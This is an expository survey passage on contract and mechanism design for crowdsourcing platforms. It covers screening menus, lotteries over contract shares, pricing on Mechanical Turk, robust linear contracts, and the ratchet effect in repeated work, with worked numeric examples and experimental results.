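If the platform ignores task 2, its best option is to always give task 1 to the same worker for 25 cents, which earns the platform 74.325 cents. One time in a hundred that worker is a novice, and the platform would rather have used the other worker, who is probably a specialist. But a novice who pretends to be a specialist gains 0.1 × 25 − 1 = 1.5 cents. To get novices to admit they are novices, the platform has to give them 1.5 cents in some other way.

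It can't do this through task 1. If novices had a small chance of doing task 1 for a large payment, specialists would claim to be novices, since they are ten times as likely to earn the payment. Task 2 avoids this problem because specialists can't complete it. The platform therefore gives task 1 to a specialist if there is one, and gives any novice who could have got task 1 by lying a small chance ε of doing task 2 for a payment L. Honesty is a best response for the novice if

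ε(0.1L − 0.2) = 0.015, or L = 2 + 0.15/ε.

| Chance that an honest novice gets task 2 | Payment for success | Platform's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Task 2 never used | – | 74.32500 cents |
| 10% | $3.50 | 74.96725 cents |
| 1% | $17 | 74.97634 cents |
| 0.01% | $1,502 | 74.97734 cents |

Each time a novice does task 2, 10 cents is wasted, so the platform wants this to happen as rarely as possible, with a larger payment to compensate. Profit approaches 74.97735 cents as ε shrinks toward 0, but at ε = 0 the novice gets no reward for honesty and the scheme fails.

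The argument applies to every mechanism, whatever its form. If a mechanism gives a novice task 2 for a payment of L, the platform can halve the chance of that assignment and raise the payment to 2L − 2. The novice expects the same gain and the platform wastes less. Any mechanism that uses task 2 can therefore be improved, and without task 2 the platform earns at most 74.325 cents. Profit has a *supremum*, a ceiling that mechanisms can approach as closely as the designer likes but never reach.

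This matters less to a designer than it sounds, because a platform that refused to pay more than $17 would earn within about a thousandth of a cent of the limit in the table. The payments are a bigger practical problem. A novice would have to trust the platform to pay $1,502 for a $1 task, and be willing to gamble on a 1 in 10,000 chance of being offered it.

### Getting close to the ceiling

With a fixed number of workers, Bollini and colleagues show how to compute a mechanism within any chosen percentage of the supremum. They describe a mechanism by the probability of each assignment after each combination of reports, and by that probability multiplied by the payment. Profit and the IR conditions can then be written as weighted sums of these numbers. The IC conditions can too, once extra variables are added to represent what a worker who lies would gain by working or shirking.

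This would make the whole problem a linear program, except that the platform can't make an expected payment for an assignment that never happens. The example breaks this rule in the limit, where the novice's 1.5 cents depends on an event with zero probability.

Bollini and colleagues replace the rule with a cap on payments, which a linear program can handle. To show that some manageable cap is high enough, they solve the program without the rule and then mix in, with a small weight, other mechanisms that together use every assignment the platform might need. Each payment is then tied to an event that sometimes happens, and profit falls by no more than the chosen percentage.

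Greater accuracy adds little computing time, but more workers add a lot, because the program lists every combination of reports. Two workers with five possible types each have 25 combinations, and ten such workers have about 9.8 million, which the single-task rule avoids listing.

### More kinds of effort, more kinds of result

Computer scientists call this combination of hidden types and hidden effort *Bayesian contract design*. Most research on it considers only one worker but allows many actions and outcomes. A translator, for example, might choose among five levels of care, and the translation might be poor, fair, good or excellent. A contract sets a payment for each outcome.

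If the platform knows the worker's type, it can find the best contract quickly. For each action, a linear program finds the cheapest payments that make the worker choose it, and the platform picks the most profitable action. If the type is hidden, different types may choose different actions under the same contract, so this method would have to check every combination of actions across types. With five actions and 20 types, there are about 95 trillion combinations.

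Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020), in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, proved that finding the best single contract or the best menu is NP-hard, and so is getting within some fixed percentage of the best profit, even with only five actions. There is therefore probably no fast method that works in every case. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022), in *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently*, strengthened the result for menus. They proved that finding a menu that earns at least 1 per cent of the best menu's profit is NP-hard, even with four outcomes and a fixed number of actions.

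These theorems concern the hardest cases, which a designer can often avoid by using a coarser model. If the number of types is fixed, known methods find the best contract or menu in a reasonable time, so a platform that sorts its workers into three or four types can still calculate one. When there are two outcomes, Castiglioni and colleagues show that a menu earns no more than the best single contract, which is easy to compute. In the example with types A and B, the task either succeeds or fails, so one posted payment was enough.

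A platform can also fall back on a *linear contract*, which pays every worker the same share of the value they produce. The best share is easy to find. If all types have the same costs and are equally common, Guruganesh and colleagues show that a contract with this share earns at least a fraction of order 1/(n log T) of the greatest possible total gain, where n is the number of actions and T is the number of types. Alon and colleagues, whose model is described in the section on French interviewers, found a guarantee that depends only on the number of actions.

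### What menus and lotteries add

A single contract can be much worse than a menu. *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) gives cases with three types where the best menu earns on the order of n times as much as the best single contract, where n is the number of actions a worker can choose from. In another of its examples, each type's contract adds a bonus for an outcome that type can reach only by working. The platform can't put all the bonuses in one contract, because each type could then collect the other types' bonuses without working.

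Menus of linear contracts are useless, since everybody picks the largest share. But the platform can gain by offering a lottery over shares. Suppose there are two equally common types:

- A "big-project" worker can produce $40 of value at a cost of $36, or nothing.
- A "small-project" worker can produce $5 at no cost, or $10 at a cost of $2.50.

If the platform pays workers a fixed share of the value of their work, it can earn at most $5 in total from one worker of each type. At a share of 50 per cent, the small-project worker does $10 of work, of which the platform keeps $5, and the other worker does nothing. At 90 per cent, both work, but the platform keeps only $4 from one and $1 from the other.

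Now suppose the platform offers a choice between a guaranteed 50 per cent share and a lottery that pays a 90 per cent share one time in three and nothing otherwise. Workers see the result of the draw before they decide what to do. The small-project worker gains $2.50 from the guaranteed share and about $2.17 from the lottery, so they take the guaranteed share. The big-project worker gains nothing from either and, by the usual assumption, takes the lottery. The platform earns $5 from the small-project worker and an average of $1.33 from the big-project worker, or $6.33 in total.

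Guruganesh and colleagues also found that the best lottery sometimes pays a worker more than the full value of the work. They proved that lotteries can multiply profit many times over when workers have many actions. But if each type can only work or not work, a single fixed share earns at least a constant fraction of what the best lottery over shares does.

Lotteries also make the calculation easier. Castiglioni and colleagues show that a platform can quickly compute a nearly optimal menu of lotteries, whereas computing the best menu without lotteries is intractable. The drawback is that few workers would recognise the scheme as a pay offer, and they would have to trust the platform to run the draw honestly.

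There may also be no best menu of lotteries, even for a single worker. In one example by Castiglioni and colleagues, no outcome is worth more than $1, yet the platform does better by offering one type a 1 in 4,000 chance of $1,000 than a 1 in 400 chance of $100, and better still with longer odds of a larger prize. As with the novices, the platform does better the more rarely a particular outcome happens, as long as it remains possible.

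### Does it help if types differ in only one way?

In *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design*, Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues (2024) give a quick way to convert any contract problem with hidden effort into one in which types differ only in a number that multiplies the cost of every action. Contract problems in which types differ in a single number are therefore not much easier than those in which they differ in several, whereas in auction theory they usually are.

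The conversion gives each original type its own copy of the actions and spaces out the costs and probabilities so widely that each type is drawn mainly to its own copies. A problem with five actions and 20 types becomes one with 101 actions and 21 types. A good solution to the new problem converts back into a good solution to the original, so a fast method for one-dimensional types would solve the original problem quickly too. Guaranteeing any constant fraction of the best menu's profit is therefore NP-hard for one-dimensional types, even when the distribution is regular enough that an auction wouldn't need ironing.

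In Bollini and colleagues' single-task model, by contrast, types have two dimensions, but the problem is easy because only one number determines how a worker ranks the offers. A designer who wants a tractable model should count the numbers that affect workers' choices and also limit the number of actions, since the conversion depends on multiplying them.

Bollini and colleagues also cite a more encouraging result for one-dimensional types, from a 2025 paper by Martino Bernasconi, Matteo Castiglioni and Andrea Celli. Their method finds, in a reasonable time, a contract whose profit is within any chosen fixed amount of the best possible. This doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, which is about earning a fraction of the best profit. If the best possible profit is a tenth of a cent, a contract that earns nothing is within a cent of the best but doesn't earn half of it. A platform with a dollar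 at stake on each task would probably be satisfied with the method.

Types with several dimensions complicate the problem even when effort isn't hidden. In 1998 Jean-Charles Rochet and Philippe Choné studied a seller whose customers differ in several tastes. Such customers have no single ranking, so the seller can't know in advance which types will be tempted to imitate which others. They found that with the best product range, groups of different customers typically buy the same product, which in one-dimensional models happens only when the distribution is irregular.

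### When one contract is enough

According to Liu (2025), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection*, Daniel Gottlieb and Humberto Moreira found a condition under which a platform can offer every worker the same contract and lose nothing. The condition restricts how actions can affect output, and the result applies to workers who don't mind risk and can't be made to pay the platform.

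Liu's own model has two types of worker, who can choose any distribution of output at a cost. The best design is either one contract for everybody or a menu of contracts with some incentives weakened. In such a menu, the contract for less able workers gives weaker incentives for some of the highest levels of output, or the contract for more able workers does so for some of the lowest. For instance, a platform might offer less able workers a plan that pays little extra for exceptional work, so that its most able workers don't choose it.

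A single contract can also be enough if the platform can charge workers for bad results. Castiglioni and colleagues show that, with one-dimensional types, one contract then does as well as any menu and is quick to compute, provided that no action's pattern of results can be reproduced by combining those of other actions. But workers may not want to sign a contract that could leave them owing money. The leases in Boston also required drivers to risk a loss, and many refused even when leasing would have left them better off.

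## Crowdsourcing prices when the distribution is unknown or wrong

The platforms in the previous section could calculate virtual utilities because they knew how common each type of worker was. Someone posting a new kind of task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, may not know this. They can learn about workers while paying them, or choose a contract that does reasonably well whichever types of workers accept the task.

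### Setting a price from earlier bids

Singer and Mittal (2013), in *Pricing Mechanisms for Crowdsourcing Markets*, designed a mechanism for a requester who wants to buy as many tasks as possible with a fixed budget before a deadline. Each worker has a private cost per task and a private limit on how many tasks they can do. Workers bid both numbers when they arrive, and the requester must accept or refuse at once. The requester knows nothing about the distribution of costs.

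The requester knows the distribution of workers' arrival times, although the guarantees require knowing only its median. Each arrival time is drawn independently from this distribution, so the early workers are a random sample of the whole workforce and their bids are a fair guide to later ones. This would fail if, for example, the cheapest workers lived in a time zone where people log on late.

The requester calculates a price from the bids of earlier workers and in effect posts it for the next ones. As in a second-price auction, a worker's bid affects whether they get work but not what it pays, so honest bidding is a dominant strategy. The proof takes arrival times as given, so it doesn't cover a worker who could wait for a better price.

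Suppose the requester has a budget of $12 and the bidders so far have costs of $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5 for one task each. The requester goes through the bids from lowest to highest, accepting each one that is no more than the budget divided by the number of bids reached, and stops at the first that is higher. The third bid passes, since $3 is less than 12/3, but the fourth fails, since $4 is more than 12/4. The price is therefore $3, and three workers accept it. A requester who knew the costs and paid each worker their own cost could buy four tasks. Singer and Mittal prove that a requester who sets the price this way can always buy at least half as many tasks as one who knows the costs and pays them.

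Since workers arrive over time, the requester divides the period into stages. Each stage covers about twice as many arrivals as the one before and has twice the budget. The last stage runs from the median arrival time to the deadline and has half the total budget. The requester recalculates the price at the start of each stage.

One worker may be able to do a large part of the job, and buying from everyone who accepts the price could exhaust the budget before that worker arrives. So in each stage, the requester buys from everyone who accepts the price until the money runs out with probability 1/3. Otherwise, it saves the stage's whole budget for the first worker who accepts the price and offers to do at least as many tasks as any earlier bidder.

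Singer and Mittal's mechanism guarantees only 1/360 of the tasks that a fully informed requester could buy on average. The guarantee is useful mainly because this fraction doesn't shrink as the number of workers or the range of costs grows.

### What Mechanical Turk workers bid

The mechanism did much better with real bids. Singer and Mittal asked workers on Mechanical Turk to estimate how much of a pie chart was red, and collected one bid from each of 391 people. The average bid was about 16 cents for six charts. In simulations using these bids, with budgets from $50 to $1,000, the mechanism bought nearly half as many tasks as a fully informed requester could, and almost as many as the best incentive-compatible scheme that collects every bid before setting a price. After 16 to 32 bids, the price usually moved by only a cent or two.

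These comparisons treat the bids as true costs. A second experiment suggests that workers misreport their costs when they can earn more by doing so. It let people bid up to 15 times and paid successful bidders whatever they had asked for. Workers whose bids always succeeded raised them, while workers who met frequent rejection lowered theirs. Only 10 to 16 bidders were left in each group by the fourth round. The experiment also didn't test whether workers bid honestly when honest bidding is in their best interest.

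Rejected workers tended to leave, even though they received 3 cents for each bid. A requester who turned early workers away just to collect their bids might therefore lose those workers. Singer and Mittal's mechanism avoids this by buying work from the first stage.

### One pay rule for everybody

A requester who doesn't know individual workers may have to offer them all the same terms. *Power of Bonus in Pricing for Crowdsourcing* (Shin, Choi and colleagues, 2021) studies how much total quality a requester loses by using a common scheme, with one pay rule for everyone, instead of a personalised scheme, which can use a different rule for each worker. In the model, workers differ in the quality s of their work and in their cost c. The requester has a separate prior for each worker and wants the greatest total quality for a given budget.

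Shin and colleagues call the gap between the two the *price of agnosticism*, and describe it with two numbers. A common rule is (δ, γ)-approximate if, with γ times the budget, it achieves at least a fraction δ of what the best personalised scheme achieves. They prove that some common rule with a bonus for quality has

δ = 1 − O(e^(−n^(1/6))) and γ = O(1),

where n is the number of workers. In a large pool, the requester can get almost all of the value by spending a fixed multiple of the budget, and this multiple doesn't grow with the pool. The theorem doesn't say how large it is.

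Without a bonus, there is no such guarantee. Suppose 100 workers each need 50 cents to do a task, but only ten of them do useful work, and the requester knows which ten. With personalised prices, the requester can buy ten useful tasks for $5. A flat price of 50 cents attracts everybody, and if the 90 careless workers come first, the requester can spend $45 and get nothing useful. By paying 50 cents only for good work, the requester gets the same ten useful tasks for $5 with one rule for everybody. Shin and colleagues prove that for some pools and orders of arrival, no flat price secures any fixed fraction of the value from personalised prices, even if the extra budget grows almost as fast as the pool.

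The proof of the positive result uses pay proportional to quality. If the requester pays αs for quality s, a worker with cost c accepts when c/s is at most α, so the rule selects the workers who give the most quality for their cost. The ratio c/s serves the same purpose as the critical value in the previous section. Workers whose ratio is well below α earn an information rent, which accounts for some of the extra budget.

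The best form of bonus depends on the pool of workers. If cost is proportional to quality, pay should also be proportional to quality. If everyone has the same cost, a single bonus for reaching a set standard works better. If everyone's quality is the same, a bonus adds nothing. This assumes that the requester can measure quality, and that workers know their own quality and can't change it by trying harder.

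Shin and colleagues tested several payment rules by asking 520 Mechanical Turk workers to correct 15 typing errors in a news article. Their benchmark, personalised pricing, had to be simulated because Mechanical Turk doesn't allow it. A payment of 50 cents, plus up to 50 cents in proportion to the errors corrected, achieved 91 per cent of the benchmark at about 1.3 times the cost, or about 70 per cent of the benchmark per dollar. A flat 70 cents cost almost twice as much as a rule with a demanding bonus but produced about the same number of corrections.

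### Adjusting a contract after every worker

*Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan, 2014) studies a requester who starts with no prior over worker types. In each round, the requester offers a new worker a contract that sets a payment for each level of quality. The requester then sees the quality of the work, but not the worker's effort, and chooses the next contract.

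This is a version of the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines while paying to play them. *Regret* is what the requester would have earned by always using the best contract on a given list, minus what it actually earned.

Suppose work can be acceptable or good. A contract then consists of a payment for acceptable work and an extra payment for good work, each between $0 and $1, so the possible contracts form a square. The algorithm, AgnosticZooming, divides this square into cells:

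1. Start with one cell, the whole square.
2. In each round, choose the cell with the highest index. The index is the cell's average profit so far, plus an estimate of how much profit can vary within it, plus five times a margin for chance. The margin is √(k log T/n), where n is the number of times the algorithm has used the cell, T is the number of rounds and k is a constant.
3. Toss a coin to decide between the cell's lowest-paying and highest-paying contracts, post that contract, and record the value of the work and the payment.
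4. Update the estimate of how much profit varies within the cell.
5. If this estimate exceeds five times the margin for chance, replace the cell with its four quarters, unless it contains only one contract on the list.

Higher rewards for quality bring the requester both better work and a larger wage bill, and the estimate of variation relies on this. Let V⁺ and P⁺ be the average value and payment at the cell's highest-paying corner, and V⁻ and P⁻ those at its lowest-paying corner. Profit anywhere in the cell must lie between V⁻ − P⁺ and V⁺ − P⁻.

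For example, suppose a task is worth $1, and 50 per cent of workers accept it at 40 cents and 60 per cent at 60 cents. At any price between these two, the requester gets an average value of 50 to 60 cents per worker offered the task and pays an average of 20 to 36 cents, so it earns between 14 and 40 cents. If another price range already earns more than 40 cents per worker, the requester needn't explore this range further.

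The general regret bound is of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)) log T, where d measures how many cells have to be explored closely. In a simple case, only good work has value and workers choose whether to make an effort. As in the previous section, they make an effort if the extra payment is at least their cost divided by their chance of success. If the supply of good work changes smoothly with this payment and profit has a clear peak, d is at most ½ and regret is of order T^(3/5) log T. A fixed grid of contracts can't do better than T^(3/4).

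Over 100,000 rounds, T^(3/5) is 1,000 and T^(3/4) is about 5,600, but these figures omit constants and logarithmic factors that could matter as much as the difference between them. The bounds also assume only a few levels of quality, because the number of contracts to compare rises steeply with each added level.

The number of worker types doesn't affect the bound. Ho and colleagues also point out that workers don't have to be fully rational. The proof requires only that raising the reward for a given level of quality makes work of at least that quality more likely. Drivers who disliked leases, as those in Boston did, would not necessarily make the algorithm fail.

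### Paying workers who agree

Sometimes the requester can't check the work at all. Liu and Chen (2016), in *Learning to Incentivize*, study yes-or-no questions for which the requester pays a bonus B if a worker's answer matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. Effort raises a worker's chance of being right from P_L to P_H. If the colleague is right with probability q, effort is worthwhile when it costs no more than

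B(P_H − P_L)(2q − 1).

Suppose effort raises a worker's accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent, and half of the worker's colleagues make an effort, so their average accuracy, q, is 75 per cent. Effort then raises the worker's chance of matching a colleague's answer from 55 to 70 per cent, so a $1 bonus for a match makes effort worthwhile for workers whose cost of effort is at most 15 cents. To find the best bonus, the requester needs to know how many workers have costs below each level.

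Liu and Chen's requester doesn't know this distribution, only the highest possible cost, so it asks workers to report their cost for each task. In some rounds it learns by drawing a cost limit at random. Workers who report a cost below the limit compete for the matching bonus, while the others receive a bonus with a probability that doesn't depend on their answers. In the remaining rounds the requester uses the limit and bonus that look best so far. It sets each worker's bonus using only other workers' reports and adds a small amount to allow for errors.

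A worker who overstates their cost can miss a profitable task, and one who understates it can end up with a task that costs more than it pays. In the equilibrium that Liu and Chen identify, reports are close to honest, and regret is of order T^(2/3) log T. However, workers could all collect the bonus by agreeing to answer "yes" without looking at the task, since their answers would match. Liu and Chen acknowledge that their scheme doesn't prevent this.

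### How many workers does a pilot study need?

A requester could instead study a sample of workers first and then fix one contract for everybody. In *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2025) calculated how large the sample must be. Suppose a task is worth at most $1, and the requester accepts a loss of up to ε compared with the best contract of a given kind, with a chance δ of losing more. For linear contracts, which pay a fixed share of output, they showed that a sample of order (log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough. They also proved that any method needs a sample of at least order log(1/δ)/ε².

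Høgsgaard (*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, 2026) closed the gap by proving that log(1/δ)/ε² samples are enough. The requester calculates the average profit in the sample for each share on an evenly spaced grid and picks the share with the highest average. A grid is good enough because a higher share never reduces output, so rounding the ideal share up to the next grid point lowers profit by no more than the distance between points.

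Halving the acceptable loss requires a sample four times as large. The theorem is less useful for estimating the actual number of workers needed. It requires about 6 million workers for a 95 per cent chance that the estimated profit from every share is within 5 cents of its true value, though Høgsgaard did not try to reduce the constants. A textbook calculation for 101 shares, one percentage point apart, shows that about 10,400 workers are enough to find a share whose profit is within 5 cents of the best.

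More flexible contracts require more data. If the requester sets a separate payment of up to $1 for each of m outcomes, the required sample also grows roughly in proportion to m. If payments have no upper limit, Dütting and colleagues prove that no finite sample is enough. For example, a promise of $10,000 for a rare outcome may look harmless if the sample contains nobody likely to achieve it.

These figures also assume that the requester can work out what sampled workers would do under any contract it is considering. The study of French interviewers inferred such responses from one pay rise, but only with strong assumptions about costs. If the requester sees only outcomes, learning can be far slower. With four outcomes, and ignoring constants, a requester who sees each worker's type after the round can reduce its average loss to 10 cents in about 400 rounds, while one who sees only outcomes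 may need a million rounds, even if all the workers are the same type.

### What a wrong prior costs

Suppose the platform in the two-job example believes that half its workers have low costs. It offers $24 for a job of size 8 and $16 for one of size 4, and earns $24 from each low-cost worker and $16 from each high-cost one. Workers still choose the intended jobs even if this belief is wrong, so the platform earns an average of 16 + 8ν dollars per worker, where ν is the true share of low-cost workers. It earns $17.60 per worker if that share is 20 per cent and $22.40 if it is 80 per cent.

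If 20 per cent of the workers in the pool are low-cost, the best menu includes a small job whose size s satisfies 10 − s = 4 + 2 × 0.2/0.8, so s = 5.5. If 80 per cent are low-cost, the platform should offer only the large job, for $16. The table shows the average profit from all three menus.

| Menu | 20% low-cost | 50% low-cost | 80% low-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size 8 for $27, size 5.5 for $22 | **$18.50** | $19.44 | $20.38 |
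| Size 8 for $24, size 4 for $16 | $17.60 | **$20.00** | $22.40 |
| Size 8 for $16 only | $6.40 | $16.00 | **$25.60** |

The even-mix menu therefore loses 90 cents per worker, or 5 per cent of the possible profit, if 20 per cent of workers have low costs. It loses $3.20, or 12.5 per cent, if 80 per cent do.

The most expensive mistake is to exclude high-cost workers who turn out to be the majority. A platform that expects 80 per cent low-cost workers and gets 20 per cent loses $12.10 of a possible $18.50. The opposite mistake costs $5.22.

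A platform with a steady flow of new workers can correct a wrong prior quickly, because each worker's choice between the two jobs reveals their type. If the true share is 20 per cent, the estimate after 100 workers will usually be between 12 and 28 per cent. Even a platform that settled on 28 per cent would set the small job at 5.22 and lose only about 3 cents per worker. A platform that offers only the large job may have more trouble learning the share, because workers who decline it may leave no record. Workers who expect to return may also have reason to hide their type.

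### Contracts for the worst case

In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson criticised game theorists for assuming that people know fine details such as each other's exact probability estimates, and called for theories that rely less on common knowledge. Economists now use "Wilson doctrine" to mean the aim of designing mechanisms that don't depend on such details. A published menu partly achieves this aim, since workers don't need to know anything about each other, but the platform still uses its prior to choose the menu.

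*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) removes the prior. The principal knows some of the actions a worker can take and has no probabilities for any others that may exist. It judges each contract by the lowest average profit the contract could bring. The worker is indifferent to risk, and payments can't be negative.

Suppose the principal knows that a worker can produce $16 of output at a cost of $4. If the principal pays half of output, the worker can gain $4 this way. They will do something else only if it brings them at least as much, so their average pay must be at least $4. The principal keeps a dollar for every dollar it pays, so it also earns at least $4 on average. In general, if the principal pays the worker a share α of output, it earns at least (1 − α)/α times the gain V that the worker can count on.

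Carroll proves that no other contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one. Take any contract w, which pays w(y) for output y and guarantees the principal a positive profit. For some κ and some positive λ, the principal's profit satisfies

y − w(y) ≥ κ + λw(y)

at every level of output, and the contract's guarantee is exactly κ + λV. Carroll finds these numbers by plotting average pay against average output for every action a worker might have. The principal's worst case lies on the edge of this region, and a straight line that touches the region there gives κ and λ.

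Now let the line itself be the contract:

w′(y) = (y − κ)/(1 + λ).

The inequality implies that w′ pays at least as much as w at every level of output, so the worker is still guaranteed at least V. Under w′, the principal's profit is exactly κ plus λ times the worker's pay, so it averages at least κ + λV. The new contract's guarantee is therefore at least as good as w's. If w′ includes a fixed payment, the principal can drop it without affecting the worker's choice, leaving only a share of output.

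Linear contracts also do best when the principal knows the average output at each level of effort but not how much output varies around it (Zuo 2026, *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*). Average pay under a linear contract depends only on average output, so the missing information doesn't affect it. But a bonus for exceptional results could cost much more or less than expected.

Carroll's result applies to a principal who chooses one contract without randomising. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, shows that choosing at random among linear contracts gives a strictly better guarantee whenever the best single contract pays a positive share. This helps only if the principal believes that randomising protects against the worst case.

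A common objection to worst-case design is that it is too cautious. In the $16 example, paying the worker half of output gives the best guarantee and leaves the principal with $8 if the worker does the known job. If the worker can do only that job, a quarter of output is enough, and the principal would keep $12. The principal gives up the extra $4 to protect against alternatives that may not exist. Some protection is still sensible, because a worker on a quarter share would just break even on the known job and would rather produce a few cents' worth of output for no effort if that were possible.

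The same problem arises in the two-job example if the platform has no idea how common low-cost workers are. The worst case is that there are none, so the platform should offer $28 for the job of size 8 and $24 for the job of size 6, which guarantees it at least $18 per worker. If 80 per cent of workers turn out to have low costs, it earns $19.60 per worker instead of the $25.60 it could have earned.

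A less cautious platform could minimise the largest possible shortfall between its profit and that of the best menu, a rule known as *minimax regret*. If it knows that the share of low-cost workers is between 20 and 80 per cent, it should set the small job at about 3.14, which limits the shortfall to about $2.24 per worker. The menu that maximises the lowest possible profit over the same range sets the small job at 5.5, and its shortfall could reach $5.22 per worker.

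## Repeated work: when a worker's choices reveal their type

A platform that learns about its pool from workers' choices, as in the previous section, can also use those choices to set the same workers' future pay. A worker who takes the demanding job shows that the work takes them little effort, and the platform may pay them less for it later. Workers who expect this turn down demanding jobs they would otherwise take. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*.

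### Two rounds of the two-job example

In the two-job example, half the workers have a cost of $2 a unit and half have a cost of $4. The best menu for a single round offers a job of size 8 for $24 and a job of size 4 for $16. Suppose everyone works for two rounds, cares about both equally and can leave after the first. The platform can see what each worker chose in the first round and change its terms before the second.

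If all workers chose the job meant for their type in round one, the platform would know every type in round two. It would then offer low-cost workers size 8 for $16 and high-cost workers size 6 for $24, and both would just break even. A low-cost worker would gain $8 in round one from either the large or the small job. Those who chose the large job would gain nothing in round two, while one who chose the small job would gain $12, because the platform would offer them the job meant for high-cost workers.

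So low-cost workers take the small job. When they all do, the platform learns nothing and has to publish the same menu again, and the workers still gain $16 over the two rounds instead of $8.

To get workers to sort themselves honestly, the platform has to pay low-cost workers in advance for the $12 they give up, which raises the pay for the large job from $24 to $36. But the large job costs high-cost workers only $32, so they now want it too. They gain $4 in round one, refuse the $16 offer in round two, and quit. Laffont and Tirole called this the "take-the-money-and-run" strategy.

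The platform can prevent this by moving the two jobs further apart. If the large job has size q and the small one size s, the large job has to pay 2q + 2s + 12, which covers a low-cost worker's effort, the rent from the small job and the $12. High-cost workers stay away if this is no more than 4q, which requires

q − s ≥ 6.

Sizes 8 and 4 are too close to satisfy the condition. The most profitable pair that does is size 9 for $36 and size 3 for $12. The platform could also offer everyone size 6 for $24 in round one, learning nothing about their types, and publish the usual menu in round two. The table compares these options. High-cost workers break even in every case.

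| What the platform does | Profit per worker, round one | Profit per worker, round two | Total profit | Low-cost worker's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binds itself to repeat the usual menu | $20.00 | $20.00 | $40.00 | $16 |
| Offers the usual menu without binding itself | $16.00 | $20.00 | $36.00 | $16 |
| Offers everyone size 6, then the usual menu | $18.00 | $20.00 | $38.00 | $20 |
| Offers sizes 9 and 3, then uses what it learned | $13.50 | $25.00 | $38.50 | $18 |
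| Offers the usual menu to workers who don't look ahead, then uses what it learned | $20.00 | $25.00 | $45.00 | $8 |

The platform profits from using workers' past choices to set their later rewards only if workers don't anticipate this. If they do, it would earn more by convincing them that it won't use those choices.

Sorting gets harder as the future becomes more important. If round two lasts twice as long as round one, then to separate the types the platform has to offer only a job of size 12 for $48, with no smaller job. It then earns nothing in round one and $50 in total. It would earn $58 by offering everyone size 6 in round one, and $60 if it could commit to the usual menu.

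### Why promises matter

A platform that can commit to both rounds in advance can do no better than repeat the one-round menu. Averaging the two jobs and the two payments that a two-round plan gives each type turns the plan into a one-round menu. Workers' costs are proportional to the amount of work, so each averaged option is worth half as much to every type as the original pair. If the plan satisfied IC and IR, the averaged menu does too. The platform earns at least as much per round from the averaged menu as from the original plan, because two equal jobs are worth at least as much to it as an uneven pair with the same total. No one-round menu earns the platform more than $20, so the two-round plan can't earn it more than $20 per round.

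The promise is hard to keep because, after round one, the platform knows which workers would do the large job for $16 and could save $8 on each by cutting their pay. In *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*, Doval and Skreta (2019) call the best mechanism under full commitment *time-inconsistent*, meaning that the designer later wants to depart from it.

In 1985 Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole studied a planner who revises a firm's incentives after seeing its output. They found that the firm's types may separate by making different choices, may all make the same choice, or may separate only partly. In partial separation, some efficient firms reveal their type and others conceal it, so the planner learns gradually. Laffont and Tirole showed in 1988 that when costs can take any value in a range, no first-round scheme separates all the types.

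The two-job example suggests why. The required gap of 6 is the size of the job that high-cost workers would get in round two, and it doesn't shrink as the types become more alike. With costs of $2, $3 and $4, the gaps would have to be at least 7 and 6, so the largest job would need a size of at least 13, but extra work beyond size 10 has negative value to the platform. Each additional type between $2 and $4 would require another large gap.

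The ordinary revelation principle also fails here, because a worker who reports their type gives the platform everything it needs to cut their pay later. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) develops a replacement in which the mechanism also specifies how much the platform learns. Besides satisfying IC and IR, the platform's later terms must be the ones it will want to offer given what it knows by then. In the table, the platform learns nothing about workers' types if it offers everyone size 6, but learns each worker's type if it offers sizes 9 and 3.

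A similar problem can arise even if workers have no private information at the start. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* considers a job whose difficulty neither side knows. A worker who secretly shirks makes the job look hard and so gets easier terms later. Stronger incentives deter shirking, but they can lead the worker to overwork now and quit once the employer concludes that the job is easy.

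### Holding back in the laboratory

According to Dan Clawson's 1980 history, which Cardella and Depew (2016) quote in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, factory workers on piece rates learned from experience how far their earnings could exceed the ordinary daily wage before the employer cut the rate. Promises not to cut the rate were of limited use, because managers could move workers to new jobs or reclassify the old ones.

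Such accounts can't show how much the workers could have produced. Cardella and Depew therefore ran an experiment at Texas Tech University, where participants filled envelopes with fundraising letters for two ten-minute periods. Everyone earned 20 cents per envelope in the first period, and a baseline group earned the same rate in the second. In another group, anyone who had completed more than 29 envelopes in the first period earned only 10 cents per envelope in the second.

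Someone able to fill 35 envelopes in the first period and 45 in the second would earn $11.50 by working at full speed and $14.80 by stopping at 29 in the first period. The table shows what participants did, including in two conditions where everyone in a group of seven had their rate cut if at least four members filled more than 29.

| Condition | Average envelopes, first period | Share who completed 29 or fewer |
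|---|---|---|
| No threat of a cut | 34.6 | 24% |
| Cut depends on own output | 29.4 | 71% |
| Cut depends on the group | 33.5 | 29% |
| Cut depends on the group, after a three-minute talk | 31.7 | 53% |

When a cut depended on the group, each member could work at full speed and hope that others would hold back, so output was close to the baseline. Much of the restriction returned when members could talk first, even though they worked behind screens and couldn't check whether others kept to any agreement. The published version, *Output restriction and the ratchet effect* (2018), reports the same strong effect of individual evaluation.

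Holding back also made people less productive later. In the second period, the group facing individual cuts averaged 39.8 envelopes, compared with 44.6 in the baseline. To check whether lower pay explained this, Cardella and Depew ran another condition in which everyone's rate fell to 10 cents regardless of output, and participants still averaged 43.6. Cardella and Depew conclude that lost practice reduced second-period output by at least 9 per cent.

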